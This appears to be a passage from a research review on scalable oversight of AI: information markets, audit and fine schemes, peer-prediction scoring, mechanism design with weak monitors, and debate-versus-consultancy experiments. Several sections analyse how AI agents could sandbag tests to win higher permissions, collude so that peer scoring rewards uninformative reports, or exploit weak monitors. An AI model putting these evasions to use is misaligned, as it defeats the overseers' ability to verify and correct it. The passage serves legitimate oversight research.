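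$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1}+0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9}\approx 0.311$$

and the gain from the claim with its context is

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1}+0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9}\approx 0.044$$

The unit is the nat, which measures information in natural logarithms. The seller can charge seven times as much by leaving out the context. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh compare $\ln 0.4-\ln 0.1$ with $\ln 0.2-\ln 0.1$, which are the gains if the event occurs. The expected gains are smaller, but the seller's incentive is the same.

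The omission also changes the company's decision. At a 10% chance of a flaw, the company plans to install the redesign. At 40%, installing it would lose 10,000 dollars on average, so the company leaves it out and values the claim at 10,000 dollars. At 20%, installing it would gain 30,000 dollars on average, so the company should install it as planned, which makes the two facts together worth nothing to it.

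| Information | Chance of a flaw | Value to a forecaster | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone, as the buyer sees it | 40% | 0.311 | 10,000 dollars |
| Claim with context | 20% | 0.044 | 0 |
| Claim alone, valued by someone who knows the context | 20% | −0.047 | −30,000 dollars |

In the bottom row, the claim on its own does harm. The forecaster would have scored better by staying at 10%, and the company pays for a message that leads it to give up a good redesign.

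A shrewd buyer might infer the context from what the seller leaves out. In the paper's example, if the other firm's database had been up to date, the two facts together would have raised the probability to 0.5 and been worth 0.511, so the seller would have mentioned the database. A buyer who knows that the seller checked the database can therefore conclude that it was outdated and set the probability at 0.2. But this works only if the buyer knows which fact is missing, and an engineer who can't assess the redesign may not know that databases matter.

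### Buying information about information

A buyer could also pay someone else to check the claim, and perhaps another person to check that person's work. Choosing what to buy is itself a decision, so sellers can offer information to help with it. The simplest way to organise this is to run the Bazaar repeatedly, using each purchase only for the decision it was meant to help. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call this successive inspection and use an example about food to show why it can fail.

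Suppose a person can eat raw legumes, boiled legumes or rice. Boiled legumes are the best choice, rice is somewhat unhealthy and raw legumes are toxic. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and another offers the fact that rice is unhealthy. An agent chooses which of these facts to pass on to the person, and a third seller offers the agent the fact that boiling removes the toxins. Under successive inspection, the agent learns about boiling, but the person doesn't. The agent's best option is to pass on the warning about toxins, so the person eats rice.

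Recursive inspection fixes this by passing on everything the agents buy. The agent at the deepest level chooses first and sees every offer. Each later agent sees what earlier agents bought, the offers it has to choose between, and any offers closer to the original decision. All the agents choose with that original decision in mind. The person who makes the decision sees only what the agents bought. In the food example, the agents can buy all three facts, so the person eats boiled legumes.

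Suppose the payment company uses this method. One seller offers the claim about the other firm for 5,000 dollars, and a fact-checker offers the detail about the database for 1,000. An agent that saw only the claim would buy it, and the company would not install the redesign. But a deeper agent sees both offers and buys the fact-check. The first agent then reads the claim together with the fact-check, realises that the company should install the redesign anyway, and rejects the claim. The company spends 1,000 dollars and installs the redesign.

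Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh compare recursive inspection with every method in which information offered to help with a decision can be used in that decision only if somebody has bought it. They prove that, before any offers arrive, a Bayesian buyer expects to do at least as well with recursive inspection as with any of these methods.

The buyer can still make purchases that aren't the best in hindsight. The payment company would have saved 1,000 dollars by buying nothing, because it was going to install the redesign anyway. The theorem also fixes the number of levels in advance and takes the sellers' offers as given. It doesn't show that anyone will find it profitable to offer the missing context, or that sellers won't change their offers once buyers adopt the method.

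Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a working server for such a market, which could be used for tasks such as product inspection and fact-checking. *Paying to Know* (2026) proposes a similar market for online shopping, in which a buyer's agent makes very small payments to unlock verified details about a product. A used-car listing, for example, normally gives facts such as the mileage and asking price for free. The proposal is deliberately idealised and mostly sets aside how sellers might skew such a market.

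### Rewarding messages that survive objection

Recursive inspection suits sellers who already have the information. An AI system in training has to put effort into producing it, so Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh designed a separate scheme, the marginal value mechanism. Developers run many copies of the same model with the same knowledge. The first copy sends the judge a message. The next can add a correction or more evidence, and the exchange continues until a copy has no expected gain from sending another message.

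Let $a_n$ be the choice that the judge would make after the first $n$ messages, and $c_n$ the cost of message $n$. When the exchange is over, the judge rewards the copy that sent message $n$ with

$$R_n=\mathbb{E}\big[U(a_n)-U(a_{n-1})\mid \text{all messages}\big]-c_n$$

Each copy's reward is therefore the amount by which its own message improved the judge's choice, but the judge estimates this amount only after hearing every message. The mechanism generalises *AI safety via market making* from yes-or-no forecasts to other decisions.

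In the forecasting example, suppose messages cost nothing and the first copy sends only the claim. A second copy can then add the context, which moves the forecast from 0.4 to 0.2 and earns 0.092. The judge, now knowing the context, gives the first copy −0.047 because the claim alone made the forecast worse. The first copy would have earned 0.044 by sending the claim and the context together.

There must be no fixed limit on the number of messages. The copies are not playing a zero-sum game, so a fixed group could agree to send a misleading set of messages that impresses the judge and raises their total reward. Such collusion becomes risky if another copy can always join in and earn a reward by exposing it.

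The paper characterises the mechanism's subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every copy does the best it can at each point, given how later copies would respond. In this equilibrium, the first copy sends a message that no later copy can gain by extending, and all the other copies stay silent. If several messages meet this condition, the first copy sends the one that the judge values most. There may still be an objection to this message, but no copy would gain by raising it, because another copy would answer it.

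This resembles an irrefutable opening argument in debate. If the other copy could profit by objecting to every message that would improve the judge's choice, the first copy sends no message and earns nothing, and the judge chooses as they would have anyway.

### When a correct claim costs too much to defend

A true message may not survive objections because answering them costs too much. In an example from the paper, a buyer chooses between options 0 and 1 and initially prefers 0. One fact shows that option 1 is better by one unit, a second fact refutes the first, and a third refutes the second. Given all the information the model has, option 1 is better. The first two facts are cheap to provide, but the third costs 100.

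No copy will spend 100 to gain 1, so the refutation would go unanswered, and a copy that sent the first fact would lose 1. The model therefore sends nothing, and the buyer chooses option 0. "Cost of defence" is Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's term for what it would take to answer such objections.

The same can happen with the payment redesign. Suppose the company thinks there is a 60% chance that the redesign is sound, and therefore plans not to install it. Test results would raise the chance to 90%, which would make installing the redesign worth 50,000 dollars. Someone could then object that the tests never sent two copies of a payment together, which would lower the chance to 50% and make installing it worth −30,000 dollars. The redesign is in fact sound, and a machine-checked proof would answer the objection and show that installing it is worth the full 70,000 dollars.

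If the proof costs 20,000 dollars, a copy that supplied it in reply to the objection would earn 50,000. The copy that objected would lose 70,000, so no copy objects. The first copy can send the test results alone and earn 50,000, and nobody has to produce the proof as long as a copy could afford to.

If the proof costs 100,000 dollars, a copy that supplied it would lose 30,000, so none would. The objection would then earn 30,000 and the test results would lose 30,000, so the first copy stays silent. The redesign is just as good as before, but the cost of defence has caused value decay, cutting its credited value from 50,000 to nothing. Credit here depends on what somebody could afford to defend, rather than on what the judge can verify, as it does under the fallback rule. Cheaper proofs would therefore raise the value of claims like this one, even if nobody wrote most of them.

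Paying nothing is safe only if the judge's original choice was safe. Here it was, because the company had planned to leave the redesign out. But suppose the company starts at 90% and plans to install a redesign in which the model has detected a flaw. The model could warn the company, but a cheap, misleading reassurance would defeat the warning. Demonstrating the flaw would cost 200,000, more than the 130,000 the warning would save, so the model stays silent. The company pays nothing for information, installs the redesign and loses 130,000. A developer who plans to release an AI system unless someone objects would be in the same position, so the safer option should be the default when nobody objects.

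### How bad could the result be?

Ideally, the model would send whichever message is best given everything it knows. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe this as the buyer's extrapolated volition, meaning what the buyer would want if they knew as much as the AI. The example with options 0 and 1 shows that their mechanism doesn't always achieve this. They hope instead to prove a limit on the loss, of the form

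$$\mathbb{E}[V(m^*)\mid K]\;\ge\;\max_m \mathbb{E}[V(m)\mid K]-\varepsilon$$

where $K$ is everything the model knows, $V(m)$ is the true value of sending message $m$ first, and $m^*$ is the message it sends in equilibrium. The shortfall $\varepsilon$ would be some measure of what it costs to defend the correct information. They have neither proved such a bound nor settled how to define $\varepsilon$.

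The payment example suggests why they think a bound might exist. With one objection and one answer, a correct claim worth 70,000 dollars will go unmade only if answering the objection costs more than that, so the company loses less than the cost of defending the claim. The general case is harder because each answer can lead to more objections that also need answers.

A bound of this kind could also be too loose to be useful. In the example with options 0 and 1, the cost of defence is 100 but the buyer loses only 1. If defending a correct safety assessment took years of experiments, the judge could be badly wrong and still be within the bound. Researchers could still use the bound to compare oversight methods, since a better method would have a smaller shortfall.

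### What if the judge isn't Bayesian?

All these results assume that the judge knows what every message implies, gives it exactly the right weight, and starts from the same prior probabilities as the AI system. Real judges may not understand a message at all. If the company's engineers can't tell what a machine-checked proof establishes, the proof won't change their minds, and the model has no way to defend the redesign.

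Judges who understand a message may still give it the wrong weight. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, describe several standard models of how people do this. In one of them, for a yes-or-no question,

$$\text{new odds}=(\text{old odds})^{\alpha}\times(\text{strength of evidence})^{\beta}$$

A Bayesian has $\alpha=\beta=1$, and someone who reacts too little to evidence has $\beta<1$. Suppose the judge reacts correctly to the claim about the other firm's failure but has $\beta=0.5$ for the context. The judge's probability of a flaw then falls from 40% to 29% instead of 20%. At 29%, the judge thinks the claim alone improved the forecast, so the claim earns 0.114 instead of losing 0.047. The first copy would still earn slightly more by including the context, but the mechanism no longer penalises it for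 leaving the context out.

Language models could act as judges, and some update their beliefs fairly well in response to evidence. Cheng and colleagues gave models evidence from historical criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. Large models' beliefs moderately matched a Bayesian's, though the order of the evidence still affected them somewhat. Smaller models were less consistent. *BASIL* (2025) describes earlier research in which language models departed from Bayesian updating more than people did.

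*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models update their opinions as a Bayesian would, without needing to know the right answers. A Bayesian cannot predict which way their own next update will go, because if they could, they would already have changed their mind. The study compared each model's opinion at the start of its reasoning with how that opinion changed, on questions about future events, disputed values and whether a conference would accept a paper. Models from several companies tended to move further towards the side they already favoured. Where the right answers were available, models that did this more were less accurate. A judge with this habit would give too little weight to a correction that arrives after a persuasive claim.

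Long exchanges may make this worse, which is a problem for a mechanism that has to allow any number of messages. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B changed its beliefs by about the right amount early in a series of games but by too little later. So a correction near the end of a long exchange might hardly affect the rewards.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's paper contains no training experiments, though Pallavi Sudhir lists training on feedback from recursive information markets as current work. The nearest evidence comes from *RLHS* (2025), which trained a small model as a shopping assistant. Rewarding immediate customer satisfaction raised satisfaction but sharply reduced the assistant's real usefulness. Training on ratings given with simulated hindsight about how the purchase turned out made it more useful. The marginal value mechanism also delays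 scoring until the judge knows more, but that extra knowledge must come from other copies of the model the judge is trying to assess.

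## Can audits or peer scoring reward honest work that is rarely checked?

A judge who cannot check every piece of work can check some of it at random and punish whatever turns out to be bad. Suppose the payment company pays a supplier a wage $w$ for each redesign. Careful work costs the supplier $c$ and careless work costs nothing. The company audits a share $q$ of redesigns, and an audit of careless work finds the flaw with probability $d$. The supplier then loses the wage and pays a fine $F$. A careful supplier earns $w-c$, and a careless one earns $w-qd(w+F)$ on average, so careful work pays if

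$$qd(w+F)\ge c$$

If $w=10$, $c=4$ and $F=10$, all in thousands of dollars, then $qd$ must be at least 0.2. If audits find every flaw, the company has to audit one redesign in five. If audits find only a tenth of flaws, $qd$ cannot exceed 0.1 and no audit rate is enough. The fine would have to rise to 30 even if the company audited every redesign, and to 390 if it audited one in ten.

Audits may also condemn good work. If they do so with probability $f$, careful suppliers pay fines too, and the condition becomes

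$$q(d-f)(w+F)\ge c$$

Large fines can make up for rare audits, but not for audits that barely distinguish good work from bad. With $d=0.1$, $f=0.05$ and every redesign audited, the fine must be 70 instead of 30. Mistaken penalties then cost a careful supplier an average of 4 per job, out of a profit of 6. If $f$ is above 0.06, any combination of fine and audit rate that deters carelessness also makes a careful supplier lose money, so the supplier will refuse the job unless the wage goes up.

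### What a fine means for a model

A model has no money to lose, so a developer can set a fine of any size without worrying about bankruptcy. In training, a fine is a low reward, which makes the behaviour that earned it less likely. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentivized" only in this sense, without assuming that a model thinks about its rewards. But unless the model does reason about its training, a penalty has no effect until an audit triggers it. If audits expose 2% of careless outputs, 72% of batches of 16 careless outputs will contain no penalty. Training also removes mainly the flaws that auditors find, so $d$ is likely to fall over time.

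Agarwal and colleagues start from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 argument that offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. In their model, a solver does the work and an auditor decides whether to check it, and both are AI systems in training. In the simplest version, an audit always reveals the truth. The solver gets $r_A$ for good work or for work that nobody audits, and $r_M$ if an audit exposes bad work. Bad work also brings it an extra gain $\Omega$. The auditor gets $r_{\text{catch}}$ for exposing bad work, pays $r_{\text{audit}}$ for every audit, and pays a further $r_{\text{fp}}$ if the work was good. Neither can gain by changing its behaviour when

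$$p_{\text{good}}=\frac{r_{\text{catch}}-r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}}+r_{\text{fp}}},\qquad p_{\text{audit}}=\frac{\Omega}{r_A-r_M}$$

Suppose $r_A=10$, $r_M=-10$ and $\Omega=4$, and the auditor gains 5 for a catch, loses 1 per audit and loses nothing more when the audited work is good. The auditor then checks 20% of the work, and 80% of the work is good. If the developer doubles the gap between $r_A$ and $r_M$, the auditor checks only 10%, but the share of good work stays at 80%, because if it were any higher, the auditor would lose by auditing and would stop. Increasing the reward for a catch from 5 to 20 raises the share of good work to 95%.

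Training doesn't generally settle at this balance, so Agarwal and colleagues let a program choose among eight sets of rewards during training. They used two copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model. One copy, the solver, wrote a program or declined, and the other, the auditor, could write one test that it expected the program to fail. Wrong programs fell from 61.9% of the solver's outputs to 28.6%, but stayed at about 60% in training runs with fixed rewards. On 400 tasks from another benchmark, the solver gave wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% for a model trained with a simple fixed reward, but it declined far more often and solved fewer tasks. The researchers ran each version only once. They also used the benchmark's own tests to set the rewards, so the experiment is evidence about how to design incentives when an answer key exists.

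### When the inspection costs as much as the work is worth

Fines are often impossible in ordinary contracts. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) consider a customer who cannot see whether a provider has substituted a cheaper model. The customer can withhold payment but cannot fine the provider. Suppose a good model costs the provider 1 to run and is worth 2 to the customer, while a bad one costs nothing and is worth nothing. The customer can tell them apart only by paying 1 for an inspection. To get the good model, the customer has to pay 1 for the inspection and 1 to the provider, which uses up the whole value of the work.

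Random inspection seems to solve this, but it leaves the customer with no best contract. The customer could inspect one job in a hundred and pay 100 if the inspection finds the good model, and nothing otherwise. The provider would still get 1 on average, and inspections would cost only 0.01 per job. Inspecting one job in a thousand and paying 1,000 would be better still, and so on for ever rarer inspections and larger payments. Saig and colleagues consider this unrealistic and suggest two restrictions, each of which guarantees that a best contract exists. Either the customer cannot commit to an inspection rate, or the payment after an inspection cannot exceed the payment without one. In this example, the limit on payments removes the whole benefit of random inspection. A customer who inspected half the jobs would have to pay 2 for every job, which is all the good model is worth.

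The customer can also save money by first looking at a free, rough signal, such as the length of an answer, and using it to decide whether to pay for an inspection. Finding the best such contract is computationally hard in general, but it is easy when there are only a few models to choose from, or when the two checks are independent and the customer wants the provider's most expensive model. Running a small random set of tests and then a larger one would be an example of independent checks.

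### Scoring reports against each other

Audits and inspections need somebody who can recognise bad work. Peer prediction avoids this need by paying each agent according to how well its report predicts other agents' reports. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), as summarised in *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), showed that if agents start from the same beliefs, each does best by reporting honestly as long as the others do, even if nobody ever learns the truth.

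Suppose half of all redesigns are sound, and two AI reviewers each form the right impression 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. Their impressions then agree with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. One way to score a reviewer is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{other's report}\mid\text{own report})}{P(\text{other's report})}$$

A match earns $\ln(0.68/0.5)\approx 0.31$ and a mismatch earns $\ln(0.32/0.5)\approx -0.45$.

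| What the reviewers do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.07 |
| One reports the opposite of its impression | −0.21 for each |
| Both report the opposite | 0.07 |
| Both always say "sound" | 0.31 |
| Both always say "sound", and the probabilities adjust | 0 |
| Both go by the number of pages, and the probabilities adjust | 0.69 |

A reviewer who lies alone earns less, but two reviewers who always say "sound" earn over four times as much as two honest ones. *Theorist Toolbox* points out this weakness, that uninformative reports can earn at least as much as honest ones. It disappears if the probabilities come from the reviewers' actual behaviour, because a report that never varies predicts nothing. Even then, the reviewers could both say "sound" whenever a redesign has over 100 pages. If half of the redesigns do, their reports will vary and always match, and they will earn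 ten times as much as honest reviewers.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, get the probabilities from a separate language model, the "expert", which estimates how likely one agent's answer is before and after seeing another agent's answer. They prove that if everyone starts from the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. When those beliefs differ, honesty is still nearly the best choice if the group is large and varied enough. The proof doesn't cover the page-count trick because it assumes each agent can base its report only on its own private answer.

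### How peer scoring works on language models

Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used pairs of answers to questions from 85 subjects to train it to prefer the answer with the higher peer score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using peer scores worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

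The method detected deception best when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A weak juror relies more on witnesses than a capable one, who can work out most of the answer alone, so an honest witness helps the weak juror more and a deceptive witness does more damage. The pattern also appeared with models from different families, and with the model that Wen and colleagues had trained to win people's approval.

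The correlation between peer scores and accuracy varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. It also depended on the expert. In one comparison, scores from a half-billion-parameter expert correlated positively with correct answers, while scores from a 7-billion-parameter expert correlated negatively. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert on a small set of questions with known answers. This is sensible, but a developer would then have to assume that the same expert also works on questions whose answers are unknown.

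They also varied how many of four agents were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deception earned more than honesty once two were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honesty usually earned more, though results were mixed when three were deceptive. The proofs do not cover collusion.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use a score that gives nothing to a judge whose verdict never varies. Three models judge whether an answer is right. For each pair of judges, the score over a batch of answers is

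$$n_{RR}\,n_{WW}-n_{RW}\,n_{WR}$$

where $n_{RW}$ is the number of answers that the first judge calls right and the second calls wrong, and so on. Suppose two judges both say "right" five times and "wrong" three times, and disagree once each way. They score $5\times3-1\times1=14$. If one of them always says "right", two of the four counts are zero and the score is zero. The payment multiplies the scores from two separate batches.

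After the judges had adjusted to these payments, their majority vote was right on 70.7% of questions in a broad knowledge test, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative method. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues' proof assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent given the correct answer, on the grounds that the judges run separately. But models that run separately may still have learned the same mistake.

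### Abilities that an agent can hide but not fake

Peer scoring as described so far draws out what agents know. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) examines more broadly what rewards and permissions can achieve when nobody knows what an AI system wants or is able to do. It assumes that a system can hide an ability by failing a hard problem on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but cannot fake an ability it lacks.

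This asymmetry makes more policies possible. Suppose system A would gain 3 by posing as system B, and B would lose 1 by posing as A. To keep A honest, the designer must add a bonus of at least 3 for reporting "A", but B would then pose as A to collect it. If B cannot pass as A, the bonus works. Bergemann and colleagues prove more generally that, with rewards that depend only on reports and actions, a designer can implement a policy if no loop of feasible misreports brings a total gain. A similar condition covers how the system acts on what it learns after reporting.

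Sometimes a designer can grant permissions but cannot pay bonuses. Suppose the payment company tests AI purchasing systems and then sets a spending limit for each. It would like to give a weak system a limit of 700 dollars and a stronger but more biased one only 500. The stronger system will fail the test on purpose to get the higher limit, so the company cannot set lower limits for systems that show more ability. Testing still works as well as knowing each system's abilities and aims if more capable systems are less biased, but it is no better than giving every system the same limit if they are more biased.

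Having several agents helps a great deal. Bergemann and colleagues prove that peer scoring can then implement any policy the agents can carry out, as long as different kinds of agent hold different beliefs about the others. Each agent's reward depends on how its report compares with the others' reports. The reward also cancels whatever the agent would privately gain from the chosen action.

Their two-agent example can be applied to the redesign. Half of all redesigns are sound, and when one is sound, both agents see a pass. When one is flawed, a randomly chosen agent sees a fail. The company wants to install the redesign only if both agents saw a pass, but the agents always want to install it.

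| Agent's report | Score if the other reports "pass" | Score if the other reports "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| "Pass" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| "Fail" | 1 | −1 |

An agent that saw a pass believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other agent saw one too. It expects a reward of 5/9 for reporting "pass" and 1/3 for reporting "fail". An agent that saw a fail knows that the other saw a pass, so its reward is 1 for reporting honestly and 7/9 for lying. In both cases, honesty earns 2/9 more. But the designer has to know what each kind of agent believes about the others, and in general may need very large rewards. Bergemann and colleagues call the result a benchmark and leave collusion to future work.

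They also study a weak monitor that oversees a stronger system. The human wants the system's action to match a number between 0 and 1 that only the system can see, and the human's loss is the square of the difference. The monitor knows the system's bias, which is how far the system wants to overshoot the number. The monitor also has a bias of its own, say 0.1. The table gives the human's average loss.

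| What the monitor can do | System unbiased | System's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject the system's use | 0 | 0.090 |
| Choose which actions to permit | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set the system's reward | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The monitor has the most control when it sets the reward, but it uses that control to pursue its own goals. If the chance that the system is biased is below about 9%, the human should let the monitor only approve or reject. Between about 9% and 12%, the monitor should choose permissions, and above about 12%, it should set the reward.

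Bergemann and colleagues also design a menu of rewards that gives the human the ideal action. The human does not need to know the monitor's bias, only a limit on how large it could be. The monitor reports the system's bias, and the reward cancels the reported amount. The reward also includes a bonus for extreme actions, which tempts the system only if the report is wrong. The monitor reports truthfully because it would dislike an extreme action even more than the ideal one. But an honest mistake would have the same effect as a lie. If the monitor understated the bias by 0.05, the system would take an extreme action 5% of the time.

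### Do copies of one model count as separate witnesses?

Peer scoring would be easy to run with many copies of one model, but their mistakes would be strongly correlated. Two copies that always form the same impression still have a reason to report it honestly, because each expects the other to agree. But their score then measures only agreement, so in the example with two reviewers, they would each earn 0.69 even if their impressions were no more accurate than a coin toss.

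Shared mistakes do more damage when one reviewer knows better. Suppose a redesign has a subtle flaw that 90% of reviewers miss. A reviewer who spots it expects the other to say "sound". With the original scores of 0.31 for a match and −0.45 for a mismatch, reporting the flaw earns −0.37 on average and hiding it earns 0.23. A written explanation might do better than a one-word verdict. Qiu and colleagues note that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so a full answer could also help the expert predict mistaken answers, if the expert can infer those mistakes from the explanation.

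Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope because their errors are often correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

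In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Peer scores based on agreement would probably have penalised the lone correct model on many of the questions the majority missed.

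Copies may also find it easier to collude. In Bergemann and colleagues' example, two agents that always report "pass" earn 0.78 each, more than the average of 0.67 they would earn by reporting honestly, and the company installs every redesign. Separate agents would not keep doing this, because either could earn 1 by switching to "fail". Copies of one model might, if the developer rewards their combined score or if each copy expects the other to reason as it does.

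Auditing a few reports would help if somebody can establish the truth about them. Reviewers who judge by page count are wrong half the time, while honest reviewers are wrong 20% of the time. Judging by page count earns a reviewer 0.63 more per report, so a fine of 42 for each mistake found would make honesty pay better even if the company audited only 5% of reports.

Another approach is to control who checks whom. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) models a team whose leader understands only one part of a project. If the members all check each other, they may all stop working, because nobody expects a competent check. The cheapest contract that prevents this arranges the checks in a chain. The leader checks the member whose task is closest to the leader's own expertise, that member's report helps to check the next member, and so on.

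The leader must pay more for each link when the tasks are less alike. Suppose a member who does no work can match the checker's report half the time by guessing, and needs 4 in expected extra pay to make the effort worthwhile. If effort raises the chance of a match to 90%, a bonus of 10 for matching is enough, and the leader pays 9 on average. If effort raises it only to 60%, the bonus has to be 40 and the average payment is 24. When assignments are public, the best one therefore keeps the team's tasks closer to what the leader already understands than the leader would choose if effort were visible. Ichihashi and colleagues show that assigning tasks at random and in secret reduces this distortion, because members know that their checker might be working on a closely related task.

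## How do debate and amplification compare in experiments?

Researchers designed debate and amplification for tasks whose answers nobody can check, but they need known answers to test the methods. They usually give tasks with known answers to a judge who doesn't know the answers. Ajeya Cotra proposed this in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* turned it into a procedure known as sandwiching. The AI system is better at the task than the judge but worse than a group of experts. The judge reaches a verdict with the system's help, and researchers check it against the experts' answers. To save money, many later studies replace the experts with an answer key and the human judge with a weaker language model.

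The payment company could run such a test on an old redesign whose flaws were discovered in use, asking a junior engineer for a verdict before and after a debate. If the debate didn't help, the company would have good reason not to rely on debates about new redesigns. A good result would show that debate can bring a junior engineer closer to what a senior one knows, but not that it would help with a flaw no engineer could recognise. Researchers can check whether the benefit shrinks as the gap in ability grows, but at some point they still have to extrapolate. In most of these experiments, AI systems argued for wrong answers only because researchers told them to, and a system that had learned to deceive people might argue for them more convincingly.

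### Can debate correct what people believe?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports five experiments with 507 people in all. The questions covered ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Each person in the debate group chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Another group took part in a consultancy, in which a single AI system argued for one of the two statements and the person could question it. The system argued for the false statement half the time.

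Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, so they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Consultancy barely changed accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, so it had more room to improve, and the two groups ended only about 9 points apart.

Combining several people's verdicts by vote helped. Groups that gave more weight to confident members went from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with one another added nothing beyond what each person had learned from reading it.

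Confidence was some guide to accuracy. People who had read a debate chose correctly 61.3% of the time, and 74.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left 27.6% of the judgements. At that threshold, a developer who followed the fallback rule and ignored unsure verdicts would lose most of the feedback, and a quarter of the rest would be wrong.

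Weaker models gained much less as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. For most of the other models, the change was small enough to be due to chance. Some of these models already knew most of the answers, so they were poor substitutes for a judge who doesn't know the answer. So the researchers also instructed models to start from a false belief about the topic. With that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it.

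The researchers also had panels of models discuss their verdicts. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models from different companies, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Copies of one model therefore seem a bad choice for a jury, as they are for peer scoring.

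### When the judge lacks a text

Debate has worked best when the debaters can see a document that the judge cannot. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared this case with others in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three of the tasks, only the debaters had an article. They could quote from it, and a tool verified their quotations. Judges did better after a debate than when they answered alone without the article, but no better than when they read it themselves.

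In the other tasks, such as mathematics and logic, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model. In these tasks, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

In the earlier studies that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues review, results also depended on who debated and how. In 2022, short debates between people did not help judges answer questions about a text that the judges could not see. In 2023, debates between skilled people did help, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. By 2024, debates between language models helped as well.

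These two gaps correspond to different reasons a judge fails. An engineer who has no time to read a million lines of code is like the judge without the article, because a debater can point to the line that matters and the engineer will understand it. The results with hidden texts are weak evidence that debate would help an engineer who has read every line and still can't tell whether the redesign is sound. The debaters in those experiments may have helped mainly by finding the right passage, and this engineer needs a different kind of help.

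### When the judge lacks skill

More recent models have produced better results in this harder case. Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge with access to the whole problem then ruled on the solution. In consultancy, the comparison condition, the strong model defended its solution with no critic.

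They scored judges by macro-F1, which guards against judges who approve everything. For each class of answer, right or wrong, one calculates

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of answers the judge correctly puts in the class, $FP$ the number it wrongly puts there, and $FN$ the number it wrongly leaves out. Macro-F1 is the average over the two classes. If 70 of 100 answers are right, a judge who approves all of them has an accuracy of 70%. Its $F_1$ is 0.82 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, which gives a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

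| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

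In the three pairs that gained, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions. Approving an incorrect solution is the more harmful mistake in training because it rewards bad work. In the two pairs that didn't gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge became less careful when a critic was present. In a sample of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts, the model had worked through the solution itself 67–82% of the time in consultancy, but only 16–31% of the time in debate, where it mostly summarised what the critic had written.

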